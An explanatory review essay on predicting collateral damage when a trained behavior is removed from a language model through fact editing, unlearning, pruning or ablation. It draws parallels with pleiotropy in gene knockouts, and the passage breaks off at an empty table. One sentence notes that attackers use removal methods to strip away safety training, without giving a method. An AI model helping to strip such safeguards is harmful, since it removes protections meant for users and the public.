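# Predicting when removing a trained behavior will damage unrelated capabilities

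## Removing a behavior and measuring what else breaks

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It learns to do this, and much else, by training on enormous amounts of writing. Some of what it learns is unwelcome. It may recite a copyrighted passage, repeat an outdated fact or explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Retraining the model from scratch without the offending material usually costs too much, so developers change the finished model instead. A removal is any such change meant to eliminate one behavior. Researchers also use removals to learn how models work, and attackers use them to strip away safety training.

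Removing a behavior from a model often causes collateral damage, meaning losses on anything outside the removal's target. For example, a model that no longer recites song lyrics may also become worse at adding numbers. Biologists face a similar problem when they delete a single gene, because one gene often affects several traits, a phenomenon called pleiotropy. In both fields, the practical question is whether researchers can use a measurement made beforehand to distinguish harmless deletions from seriously damaging ones.

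A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes from those parameters and a particular piece of text. They pass through a stack of layers, in which attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and blocks of artificial neurons, called MLPs, process it at each position. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a given set of text, so lower is better. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training takes many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

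### Four ways to remove a behavior

Fact editing changes what a model asserts about one thing, such as who runs a company. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) frames the task as minimizing the loss on the edited fact while keeping the change in loss on a reference set of other text within a small tolerance. One well-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), alters the weights of a single MLP layer (*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, 2026). It adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix W, which becomes W + uvᵀ. For an activation x, the layer's output changes by u multiplied by the overlap between v and x. The output stays the same only when x is at right angles to v, so the edit also affects other subjects whose activations overlap with v even slightly. This is about the simplest way an edit can cause collateral damage.

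Unlearning is further training against a forget set, the examples that define what the model should lose. The crudest version, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. Many later methods also keep the loss low on a retain set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods whose result is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from a model retrained on everything except the forget set. Much of the work on language models never tests for that, and the word is now commonly used for any further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge or behavior.

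Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. In BalancedSubnet, a method for suppressing memorized text, an optimizer finds MLP weights to delete so that the loss is high on the memorized text and low on the rest. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, prune combinations of weights instead of single ones. They rewrite each weight matrix as a sum of components and rank the components by how sharply the average loss over a large sample of text curves when the weights move along them. Then they delete the components with the least curvature, which respond more strongly to memorized passages than to other text.

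A direction is a vector in the space of a model's activations that tracks some concept or behavior. To ablate a direction, researchers scale its vector to length one, giving r, and replace each activation x with x − (r·x)r. This deletes the part of x lying along r and keeps the rest, so the model also loses any other use it made of r. Researchers also ablate neurons, attention heads or whole layers by fixing their activations at zero, at an average value, or at the value they take on some other text. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that setting activations to zero can push them far outside their normal range and so harm a model even if the ablated parts were unimportant.

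### Collateral damage and locality

Locality is the degree to which an edit leaves everything outside its target unchanged. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) defines the usual score as the share of out-of-scope prompts on which the edited model still gives its old answer. The companion score, reliability, is accuracy on the edited facts. Recent methods do better on reliability than on locality. After 3,000 successive edits on a standard question set, *KLOD* (2026) reports 99.9% reliability for its own method on two small open models, Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Locality was 86.5% on the Llama model and 78.5% on the Qwen model.

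These scores need careful interpretation because a changed answer is not always a worse one. They also depend on which prompts the tester picks, so *UniEdit* (2025) grades prompts by how much they share with the edit, from facts that have nothing in common with it to facts that share its subject, relation or object. A good score on short factual prompts also does not rule out harm elsewhere. Ikram and colleagues warn that edits can appear to succeed while reasoning, instruction-following or even fluency gets worse.

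Unlearning studies often compare perplexity before and after. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, turn the comparison into a collateral damage ratio:

ρ = log(perplexity after ÷ before, on other text) ÷ log(perplexity after ÷ before, on the forget set)

If perplexity quadruples on the forget set and doubles on some other text, ρ is log 2 ÷ log 4, or 0.5. A value near zero means the unlearning was selective, and a value of 1 means perplexity rose by the same factor on both. Dividing by the effect on the target makes sense because a removal that barely works will do little harm. Perplexity is easy to compute on any text, but it is a poor guide to what a user would notice. When Su and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity on distant topics rose to 2.31 times its old value, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions on those topics fell only from 59.0% to 56.2%.

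*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) counts a loss as collateral only if retraining without the forget set would have avoided it. A model that had never seen a certain chemistry textbook would be somewhat worse at chemistry, so an equal loss from unlearning the textbook would not count. This standard is attractive when the forget set is precisely defined. For a goal such as "stop helping with weapons", nobody can say exactly which training examples to leave out, so the original model is the only practical baseline.

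### Why averages hide damage

Suppose a model recites lyrics, answers history questions and does arithmetic. A developer wants to remove the recitation and has two methods for doing so. The scores below are invented percentages.

| Task | Before | After method A | After method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting lyrics (the target) | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| History questions | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Arithmetic | 40 | 20 | 30 |
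| Average of history and arithmetic | 60 | 50 | 50 |

Both methods remove the target behavior equally well, and both lower the average score on the other tasks by ten points. Method A leaves the history score unchanged and halves the arithmetic score, while Method B retains 87.5% of the history score and 75% of the arithmetic score. This difference would matter a great deal to someone who uses the model for bookkeeping, but it doesn't show up in the average. The problem gets worse with larger test suites. If one task out of 20 loses half its score and the other 19 lose nothing, the model retains on average 97.5% of its performance, so the removal looks clean.

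Real models show the same pattern. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on synthetic news stories cut its score on a set of hard mathematics problems from 49.9 to 24.5, but its score on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell only from 53.7 to 52.3. The mean over all seven benchmarks fell by about eight points. That training added facts instead of removing them, but an average can hide a large loss on one benchmark in either case.

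In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for concentrated damage after a true removal. They studied a model that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on the forget set, in this case a collection of texts on hazardous biology. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, had dropped from 58.5% to 57.4%. Ko and colleagues then trained a second model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail, and filtered out invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget set. The unlearned model received the lowest possible grade on 98.7% of the 75 remaining questions, while the original model had averaged 7.7 out of 10 on them. Because the search selected for questions that produced failures, the 98.7% is not an estimate of how much knowledge the model lost, but it does show that a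 model can have severe gaps even when its score on a standard exam falls by only about one point. A useful predictor therefore has to forecast the damage to each task, or at least the worst case, as well as the average.

### Three senses of "unrelated"

Collateral damage is most surprising when it affects an ability unrelated to the behavior being removed, but "unrelated" has at least three meanings. Two abilities may involve different subject matter, as lyrics and arithmetic do. They may be uncorrelated in performance, so that a model's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other. Or they may be causally independent, so that removing one doesn't change the other.

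Few capabilities look unrelated when judged by how test scores correlate across models. *One Capability or Many?* recounts earlier work by Ilić and Gignac, who compared 591 models on twelve tests and found a mean correlation of 0.73 between tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, likewise find a single general factor behind ten benchmarks in 156 models. However, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, though some of its correlations rest on as few as five models. Correlations across models are also weak evidence about how capabilities are connected inside any one model. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so two capabilities can correlate across models even if removing one would not damage the other.

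Showing that two abilities are causally independent requires an intervention. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, identified the 0.1% of neurons most important to each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. They ablated each task's neurons and tested the model on every other task, for 2,070 pairings, in six models. Accuracy dropped by 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much the same selectivity for single neurons but not for larger components. When they ablated the attention heads and whole MLP blocks that mattered most to one task, performance on an unrelated task fell about as much as performance on the task itself. Two abilities can therefore be independent when neurons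 are removed but entangled when larger components are, so anyone claiming causal independence has to specify the kind of removal.

The pruning experiment of Merullo and colleagues shows that two capabilities can be unrelated in one of the three senses and related in another. Their edit to OLMo-2 7B, an open model, cut exact recitation of memorized passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Logical reasoning kept 95–106% of its original score, while arithmetic-heavy tasks kept 66–74%. In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recited passages and arithmetic have no subject in common, yet removing the first damaged the second. Mathematics and computer science are close in subject, and the general pattern across models suggests that their scores should be correlated. Yet within a single broad exam, the edit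 lowered mathematics from 23.4% to 15.8% and left computer science almost unchanged, at 26.1% before and 26.3% after. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized its sums or computes them through narrow, specialized weights.

### What a predictor has to do

Proposed predictors of collateral damage fall into two groups. Geometric predictors use distances, angles or overlaps, without testing how the model responds to any change. Su and colleagues, for example, convert each passage into a vector with a separate, small text-embedding model. They average the vectors separately for the forget set and the text at risk, then measure the distance between the two averages, or centroids. They predict less damage when the distance is greater.

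A causal predictor uses how the model's output responds to an actual or very small change. Ikram and colleagues estimate the harm from a parameter change Δ as ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H describes how sharply the loss on other abilities curves in each direction in parameter space. A change of the same size can do almost no harm in a direction where the loss is flat and a lot of harm in one where it curves sharply. Trial removals on a copy of the model are also causal, and they measure separability, which is how much a behavior can be reduced before other capabilities decline too.

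Either sort of prediction is useful only if it relies on measurements made before the removal. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied what models forget when they learn a new task. It found that forgetting tracks the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities on the new task have moved from those of the original model. This relation accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy network and 71% in language models. But computing the divergence requires the changed model, so a developer can monitor it during training and stop early, but cannot use it to decide whether to begin.

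A predictor must also work on behaviors and models it was not fitted on. Su and colleagues tested transfer to new behaviors by holding out whole subject areas. When they held out each of nine topics in turn, one predictor for gradient ascent on a Qwen model explained 87% of the variation in damage, but it explained 26% on a tenth topic kept entirely separate. The performance of other predictors dropped much less. The researchers fitted separate predictors for each model and unlearning method, so they did not test transfer from one model to another.

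Finally, a predictor must beat simple baselines. One is the size of the change. *BetaEdit* (2026) tracks the total change in the weights over 2,000 successive edits and finds that large accumulated changes degrade MMLU scores, so an elaborate predictor may be measuring little more than that total. Another is a random removal of equal size, since deleting any sufficiently large part of a network does some harm. As a control for their ablations, Li and Subramani deleted the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same types. On a test of Boolean logic, ablating the supposedly crucial parts hurt performance little more than ablating random ones.

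A predictor that takes little compute can also serve as the baseline for one that takes more. Su and colleagues compared how well their full set of 80 features and the relation between the two centroids alone ranked cases from least to most damaged on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For gradient ascent, the full set did better, with a rank correlation of 0.54 against 0.43. For UNDIAL, an unlearning method that trains the model on adjusted versions of its own outputs, the full set reached 0.59 and the centroid relation alone reached 0.60, so the additional features did not improve the ranking.

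## How geneticists count the effects of deleting one gene

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for making a protein, and a trait is any observable characteristic of an organism, such as height or blood pressure. Pleiotropy is when a single gene, or a single mutation (a change in the DNA), affects more than one trait. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* (Geiler-Samerotte, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces the subject with a well-known example, the inherited disease phenylketonuria. People with the disease have a faulty gene for the enzyme that converts phenylalanine, an amino acid found in food, into another amino acid, tyrosine. Without treatment, the failure of this one chemical step affects both their nervous system and their skin color, which seem unrelated.

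Geneticists study pleiotropy most directly with a knockout, an organism in which they have deleted or disabled one gene. They test it for as many traits as they can and compare it with organisms that are identical except that they still have the gene. Any reliable difference in a trait is therefore an effect of losing the gene. The number of traits that change is the gene's degree of pleiotropy.

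### Vertical and horizontal pleiotropy

In vertical pleiotropy, one trait changes another, or a single shared cause changes both. *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang, 2023) gives sickle cell disease as an example. The mutation makes hemoglobin clump when oxygen is low, and the clumps bend red blood cells into a sickle shape. The bent cells move poorly through small blood vessels, so the surrounding tissue gets too little oxygen. Phenylketonuria also counts as vertical, since one chemical failure produces both symptoms. In horizontal pleiotropy, a gene acts separately on otherwise independent traits. Some mutations in the human gene CryAB are associated with both cataracts and a disease of the heart muscle, because the eye and the heart use its protein for apparently unrelated purposes.

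If a gene serves two independent traits, a more precise change might remove the target trait and spare the other. That won't work if losing the target trait itself harms the other, because every method that removes the target will then do the same harm.

Researchers have usually told the two kinds apart by judging which traits are independent, but those judgments can change. One mutation makes tomatoes ripen evenly and taste bad. These effects looked separate until biologists traced both to a protein that promotes the development of chloroplasts, which influence both color and sugar. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues wanted a test that relied less on such judgments. Genetically identical cells still differ by chance, so they reasoned that if two traits are inherently linked, a chance disturbance to one will also show up in the other. If the traits vary together only among cells with different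 genes, the genes must be creating the link.

They tried this on 374 strains of yeast bred from two wild parents, one from soil near an oak tree and one from a wine barrel. They photographed about 800 cells per strain and measured 167 features, such as cell size and the angle of the bud that becomes a new cell. For 5,645 pairs of features, they calculated the correlation across genetically identical cells within a strain and the correlation across the strains' averages.

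Most features were nearly independent within a strain, with 74% of pairs correlated at less than 0.2. At least one region of the genome affected both features in 75% of the pairs above 0.2, compared with 36% of the pairs below it. This is evidence of vertical pleiotropy, and it means that a correlation measured without changing any genes helps to predict which traits a genetic change will affect together. Horizontal pleiotropy appeared as correlations that were stronger between strains than within them, which was true of 25% of all pairs and 43% of pairs in which some region affected both features. Correlations between test scores across many language models resemble the between-strain correlations, which in yeast often overstated how closely two traits were linked within any one strain.

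Zhang objects that the relationship between two traits is not the same as the relationship between a mutation's effects on them. Suppose a mutation raises the risk of high blood pressure and also shortens life. Zhang would compare people with and without the mutation who have similar blood pressure. If the difference in lifespan disappears, blood pressure explains it and the pleiotropy is vertical. If the difference stays the same, the pleiotropy is horizontal, and if it only shrinks, both kinds are present. Two mutations could give different results even though the overall correlation between blood pressure and lifespan is the same. This objection seems right for predicting the damage from a particular deletion, and a general correlation between traits provides only a first estimate.

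Even that estimate depends on the conditions. Cell size and the width of the neck joining the bud to its parent correlated at only 0.15 within strains, partly because the neck starts out narrow even in large cells. When the researchers compared cells at the same stage of division, the correlation rose toward the between-strain value of 0.40. A drug that interferes with the protein Hsp90 also changed the within-strain correlations, with larger changes at higher doses. The team also examined 94 yeast lines that had picked up an average of four single-letter mutations each. In a few lines, some correlations were more than four standard deviations from the average across lines.

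### Modular and universal pleiotropy

Biologists have long disagreed about how far the effects of a single gene spread. The universal view is that every gene affects every trait, though often by a tiny amount. Its proponents argue that all the genes in a cell draw on the same raw materials and protein-making machinery, so a change to one slightly disturbs the rest. The biochemists Kacser and Burns stated this view most clearly, according to *The many faces of pleiotropy* (Paaby and Rockman, 2013).

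Universal pleiotropy also appears as a mathematical assumption. In 1930 Ronald Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and a mutation as a random step. Such a step almost always moves the point at least slightly along every dimension, so every mutation changes every trait. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* (Yıldırım and James, 2026) still lists universal pleiotropy among the assumptions of the classic model. Paaby and Rockman argue, however, that neither Fisher nor Sewall Wright, whom biologists also usually credit with the idea, believed it literally. They say both men claimed only that mutations usually have several effects.

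On the modular view, a gene affects a group of related traits and has little effect on others. Zhang, one of the view's main advocates, points to networks that connect each gene to the traits it affects in yeast, worms and mice. These connections cluster far more than in networks with the same number of links placed at random. Zhang also argues that universal pleiotropy is not a scientific hypothesis, because its defenders can blame any missing effect on an experiment too small to detect it. In *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025) judge that recent studies favor the modular view.

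*On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (2012) shows that models in which every gene affects every trait, but by varying amounts, can also give results much like the experimental ones, including apparent modules. The clustering therefore does not rule out that possibility, and the dispute is mostly about effects too small to detect. Kacser and Burns themselves expected a mutation to have no detectable effect on most distant traits, so someone deciding whether a deletion is safe would often reach the same conclusion under either view.

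### Why counts of affected traits disagree

A count of affected traits depends on what counts as a separate trait. A tree's height and twice its height are one trait, but Zhang asks whether the lengths of a person's left and right arms are one trait or two, and raises the same question about an arm and a leg. In practice, researchers usually drop only the traits that are perfectly correlated. The way traits are grouped can change the count greatly. Barbitoff and colleagues describe two analyses of UK Biobank, a large collection of British genetic and health data. One grouped traits into broad domains and found signs of pleiotropy in more than half of the human genome. The other grouped traits by how strongly they correlated and found signs of it in 5.4%.

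Researchers can also disagree about a single set of experiments. In one large study, biologists turned down the activity of worm genes one at a time and looked for 45 possible defects in the first few divisions of the embryo. According to Paaby and Rockman, a later analysis of the data found an average of 4.6 defects per gene and described pleiotropy as low. Zou, Sriswasdi and colleagues (2008), in *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis*, counted about seven per gene and concluded that pleiotropy was extensive.

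A second problem is that researchers must choose how large a difference has to be to count as an effect. A lenient threshold counts some chance differences as effects, and a strict one misses small but real effects. Suppose two genes each affect all 100 traits measured. Measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, and only differences larger than 3 count. The first gene's true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second's have a standard deviation of 3. If effects and errors both follow normal curves centered on zero, the researcher will on average find fewer than one affected trait for the first gene and about 34 for the second. The first gene would look almost harmless and the second selective, even though both affect every trait.

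Zhang suggests measuring how widely a deletion's effects are spread instead of counting those that pass a threshold. In the invented case, that would mean reporting the standard deviations, 0.5 and 3, which describe the difference between the genes better than the counts do. But the spread is still misleading if the traits are poorly chosen.

The hardest effects to count are those on traits nobody measured. Biologists who find a mutation that causes heart disease tend to look for its other effects in the heart and blood vessels, so they are less likely to find effects on the kidneys, for example. Dikicioglu, Pir and Oliver (2013) note in their review, *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering*, that deleting a gene can alter a yeast cell's metabolism even when it leaves growth unchanged.

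Researchers sometimes measure an effect but don't count it because their definition excludes it. One yeast study tested growth in 21 environments and counted an effect only where a strain's growth differed from its own growth under normal conditions. Paaby and Rockman point out that a strain growing slowly everywhere therefore scored zero.

### What large collections of knockouts show

Most large surveys find that a typical gene affects a small share of the traits tested, while a few genes affect many. On a graph, this gives an L shape, with a tall bar at the low end and a long tail. Zhang reports these medians from one analysis of five data sets:

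| Organism and type of trait | Traits tested | Median number affected |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast, cell shape | 279 | 7 |
| Yeast, growth in different environments | 22 | 2 |
| Yeast, physiological functions | 120 | 1 |
| Worm, early embryo | 44 | 4 |
| Mouse, body form and physiology | 308 | 6 |

Paaby and Rockman accept that the pattern is consistent but dispute what it means. The analysis left out genes with no detected effect, and the yeast screens left out 1,105 genes whose deletion kills the cell. A dead cell differs from a living one in every trait, so these genes arguably have the most effects. Including them changes the distribution from L-shaped to U-shaped, with one peak at few or no effects and another at the maximum.

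The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium is knocking out the mouse's protein-coding genes one by one and running a standard set of tests on each knockout. Powell, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *Genic constraint against nonsynonymous variation across the mouse genome*, analyzed 3,268 of these knockouts. They counted a difference from normal mice only if its p-value was below 0.0001, a strict threshold. They detected no differences in 11.3% of the knockouts, a difference on one measurement in 19.3%, and differences on more than one in 69.4%. Most genes still affected only a small share of the traits tested, which is compatible with an L-shaped distribution.

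These mice were also survivors from a larger set of 5,252 knockouts, in which 1,372 deletions killed all the affected mice before weaning and another 519 killed some of them. Counting those 1,891 deletions as affecting more than one trait would raise the share with multiple effects from 69% to about 81%.

Yeast provides a much larger set of tests. Turco, Chang and colleagues combined 14,495 published screens of a shared collection of about 5,000 strains, each missing one gene, into a dataset called the Yeast Phenome (*Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, 2023). A deletion's effect in a screen counted as strong if its strain was more than three standard deviations from the most typical strain. Depending on the gene, deletion had a strong effect in about 0 to 31% of screens. The mean was 1.8% and the median 0.6%, so a few genes account for much of the total number of strong effects.

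A short list of tests can easily miss a deletion's effects. If 20 screens were picked at random and their results were independent, a gene at the median, with strong effects in 0.6% of screens, would have only an 11% chance of showing even one. A gene with strong effects in 31% of screens would almost certainly show several. A small set of tests can therefore identify the most broadly damaging deletions, but it will usually miss severe damage that appears in only a few screens.

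The screens are far from independent, since 53% measure cell growth and 42% measure gene activity. Most of the growth conditions also involve adding a chemical. This helps explain why the genes for making tryptophan, an amino acid, seem so important. Deleting one has strong effects in an average of 12.5% of screens. Strains missing these genes, or the genes for tryptophan's chemical precursor, are sensitive to 1,138 compounds. Turco and colleagues infer that the compounds interfere, directly or indirectly, with how cells take in or use tryptophan. More than a thousand apparent effects may come from one weakness that the chosen screens exposed repeatedly.

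### Deletions that look harmless

About 80% of yeast gene deletions have no obvious effect in a nutrient-rich medium. In *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008) ran 1,144 assays that exposed deletion strains to chemicals and other stresses. In at least one condition, 97% of the deletions had a measurable effect on growth, including most of those that had seemed harmless in the rich medium.

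With so many tests, some will be positive by chance. If each test had a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, a deletion with no effects would have a 68% chance of at least one positive result in 1,144 independent tests. The exact figure of 97% therefore depends on how strict the threshold was. Turco and colleagues likewise found at least one strong effect for virtually every gene, but that standard is easy to meet across thousands of screens.

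Evidence of damage is stronger when the damage makes biological sense. For example, strains that cannot make tryptophan fail to grow when the medium contains too little of it, but a test in a medium with plenty of tryptophan would miss the problem. Finding no effect in one environment, or on one set of tests, is therefore weak evidence that a deletion is harmless. Similarly, a language model that keeps its score on a standard exam after a behavior is removed may still have lost other capabilities.

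### Where the comparison with models holds and breaks

A geneticist deletes a gene and tests many traits, much as a model researcher ablates a component and tests many abilities. Both learn about cause and effect because they make the change themselves, and both get counts that depend on the tests, the threshold and the baseline. Both can also underestimate the damage by excluding fatal cases, as model researchers would if they discarded every removal that left a model unable to write coherent text.

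A gene is a better-defined target for deletion than a trained behavior. It is a discrete, inherited unit with a known location, and every cell of a yeast strain normally carries the same version. Hundreds of laboratories could therefore test the same 5,000 deletions. A trained behavior, such as reciting lyrics or refusing a harmful request, is a trait because it is something a model does. Researchers have no list of where its parts are, so they have to find them before deleting anything.

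That search resembles forward genetics, in which biologists start with a trait and look for the DNA responsible. They often find only a region containing several genes. If one gene affects cell size and its neighbor affects nuclear shape, the region will seem pleiotropic even though neither gene is. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues treated regions as separate when they were far enough apart to have about eight genes between them. To check some of the most pleiotropic regions, they swapped individual genes between the two parent strains. Swapping the gene HOF1 reproduced much of the difference between the parents across many features. Swapping RAS1, their candidate in another region, had no significant effect on most features.

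A researcher who traces a model's behavior to too large a component can make the same error, because that component may contain separate mechanisms for two abilities. This could explain why Li and Subramani found that ablating single neurons caused more selective damage than ablating larger components.

To compare genes, researchers conventionally measure each gene's pleiotropy by disabling it completely. Less drastic mutations can have much narrower effects. Paaby and Rockman give the example of pitx-1, which stickleback fish need to survive. Some of these fish have nevertheless evolved smaller pelvises through mutations that affect only part of what the gene does.

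Researchers have no agreed equivalent of a complete gene knockout for a model's behavior, so when they predict damage to other capabilities, they have to specify the behavior, the method of removing it, and how strongly that method is applied.

Tests on models are easier to repeat than tests on yeast. When Turco and colleagues compared 164 pairs of yeast screens that had measured nearly the same thing, only 30% of the pairs gave similar results across the deletion strains. A researcher can save an exact copy of a model, delete a component, restore it and run the same prompts each time.

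## Which properties of a gene predict a damaging deletion

Before deleting a yeast gene, a geneticist can look up which other proteins the gene's protein binds to, whether the genome contains a similar gene, and how little the gene has changed during evolution. Biologists have deleted nearly every yeast gene, so they can check which of these properties would have predicted the damage. They use two main measures of damage. Some record only whether a gene is essential, meaning that the organism dies or cannot reproduce without it. Others count how many traits change or identify which ones. How well a property predicts damage may depend on the measure.

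### Highly connected proteins

Many proteins work by attaching to other proteins. Biologists draw these attachments as a network, with a point for each protein and a line between any two that interact. A protein's degree is its number of lines, and the proteins with the most lines are called hubs. Jeong and colleagues found that yeast proteins with many partners were about three times as likely to be essential as proteins with few, according to *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential* (Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues, 2008). This pattern, which became known as the centrality-lethality rule, suggested that biologists might use a map of the network to predict which deletions would be fatal.

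Biologists have offered three explanations for the rule. Jeong and colleagues proposed that hubs hold the network together. Removing hubs breaks up the network faster than removing the same number of random proteins, so if a cell needs its proteins to stay connected, losing a hub should be especially harmful.

He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, argued that the shape of the network has nothing to do with it. In their view, a few interactions are essential, and losing either partner in one of them kills the cell. A hub has more interactions, so it is more likely to have at least one that matters. If a share α of interactions are essential and lie at random in the network, and each protein also has a probability β of being essential for some other reason, then a protein with k partners is essential with probability

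P = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ(1 − β)

To estimate α, He and Zhang used a network of 4,126 proteins and 7,356 interactions, of which 807 joined two essential proteins. They randomly rewired the network 10,000 times, keeping each protein's degree the same, and found an average of 593 such interactions. If the whole excess came from essential interactions, α would be about 2.9%. They used simulations to estimate β at about 12.6%. With these values, the formula gives a protein with one partner a 15% chance of being essential and a protein with ten partners a 35% chance. It matched the observed shares well for proteins with up to ten partners. In a separate check, 11.9% of 1,952 proteins with no known interactions were essential, which is close to β.

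Zotenko and colleagues proposed instead that hubs tend to be essential because they belong to groups of proteins that interact densely, share a function and are mostly essential. Many of the proteins that assemble ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, form such a group. When a group like this is large, its members have many partners, and they are essential because the cell cannot live without the group's function. On this account, a high degree does not itself make a protein essential.

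Zotenko and colleagues tested all three explanations on six versions of the yeast network. They used several versions because biologists study essential proteins more closely, so they may find more of those proteins' partners. Some versions came from small-scale studies, some from large automated experiments, and one from computer predictions. The rule was weak in the smallest version, which covered 400 proteins and relied on a single screening technique, but clear in the other five.

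Essential proteins did slightly less to hold the network together than nonessential proteins of the same degree, which is evidence against the idea that hubs are essential because they hold it together. In the network drawn from small-scale studies, removing every essential protein left 57.8% of the proteins in the largest connected piece, while removing the same number of nonessential proteins with matching degrees left 55.1%. The researchers also tested betweenness, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other proteins run through a given one. After they controlled for degree, betweenness had no statistically significant correlation with essentiality in any of the six networks, even though in some of them it identifies the proteins that hold the network together better than degree does. He and Zhang had also concluded from their own network that holding the network together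 doesn't explain why hubs are essential.

The essential-interaction model failed a different test. Two proteins that don't interact cannot share an essential interaction, so under the model, knowing whether one is essential should not help predict whether the other is. Zotenko and colleagues examined pairs of proteins that did not interact but had at least three partners in common. In one network, both proteins were essential or both were nonessential in 61% of these pairs, while the model predicted 51%. The other three networks they tested also had more matching pairs than predicted. They excluded two more networks, in which lines represent membership in the same group, because He and Zhang's model was not meant for networks of that kind. He and Zhang's formula can still describe how essentiality rises with degree, but that doesn't show that their proposed mechanism is right.

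The group explanation did better. Depending on the network, 76–85% of hubs inside the essential groups were essential, compared with 13–35% of hubs outside them, a rate close to the average for all proteins. Because the researchers selected the groups for being rich in essential proteins, fewer essential hubs would be left outside them even if the groups meant nothing. To check whether this explained the difference, they reassigned the "essential" labels at random among proteins of the same degree and repeated the selection 100,000 times. On average, 25–51% of the hubs outside the selected groups were then essential, well above the real figure in each network. Degree kept a little predictive value among proteins outside the essential groups, where its rank correlation with essentiality was still 0.17 in two of the networks.

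In essential dense groups, 74–81% of the proteins were essential, compared with 6–12% in other dense groups. Knowing that a protein belongs to a dense group is therefore not enough to predict the effect of deleting it. A biologist also has to know what happens when other members of the group are missing, which the network map does not show.

### Partners in the same protein complex

A protein complex is a set of proteins that bind together stably and work as a unit. Fraser and Plotkin (2007), in *Using protein complexes to predict phenotypic effects of gene mutation*, tested whether deleting one member has the same effects as deleting another. They used growth measurements for more than 4,200 yeast deletion strains under 82 conditions, mostly drugs and other chemicals. They counted two genes as a match if the growth of their deletion strains had a correlation above 0.8 across the conditions.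 Only about one pair in 4,000 matched.

Fraser and Plotkin then compared 20 kinds of information that might identify matching pairs, including whether two genes are active at the same times, whether their proteins sit in the same part of the cell, and whether scientific papers mention them together. Nineteen raised the share of matches to at least twice the level expected by chance. The three that raised it more than 80-fold were all lists of protein complexes. None of the 190 combinations of two kinds of information did significantly better than the best list of complexes alone. The other predictors seem to have worked largely because they picked out members of the same complex.

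Even with these large ratios, few pairs match. When one pair in 4,000 matches by chance, an 80-fold improvement means that about 2% of pairs match, and the highest ratio Fraser and Plotkin mention for yeast, 310-fold, means about 8%. A cutoff of 0.8 is strict, and many pairs below it may still resemble each other, but a partner's deletion is only a rough guide to the full pattern of damage.

The approach also gave some results in people, although few human complexes were known at the time. Pairs of proteins that interact physically and whose genes are active together served as a substitute. Of the 92 pairs that met the strictest standard, 10 were already known to cause the same disease, about 3,000 times the rate for random pairs. Some of this difference may be circular, because researchers may look for interactions between proteins they already connect with one disease.

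The Yeast Phenome, the collection of about 14,500 screens described earlier, supports the link in reverse, from deletion effects to shared complexes. Turco and colleagues found that similar deletion effects were better evidence that two genes belong to the same complex than shared activity patterns or any of the other data they compared. For genes in the same chemical pathway, shared activity patterns were better evidence than similar deletion effects.

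The complex-based predictor is more informative than degree because deleting a gene's partner in the complex indicates which conditions the cell will do poorly under, while degree at best indicates how severe the damage will be. But the predictor requires that someone has already deleted the partner and tested the resulting cells under those conditions.

### Duplicates, genetic interactions and evolutionary constraint

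Turco and colleagues also asked what distinguishes genes whose deletion has many strong effects. They compared the 10% of genes with the most effects to the 10% with the fewest and reported the differences as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of something in one group divided by its odds in the other, where the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

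| Property | Odds ratio, most effects against fewest |
|---|---|
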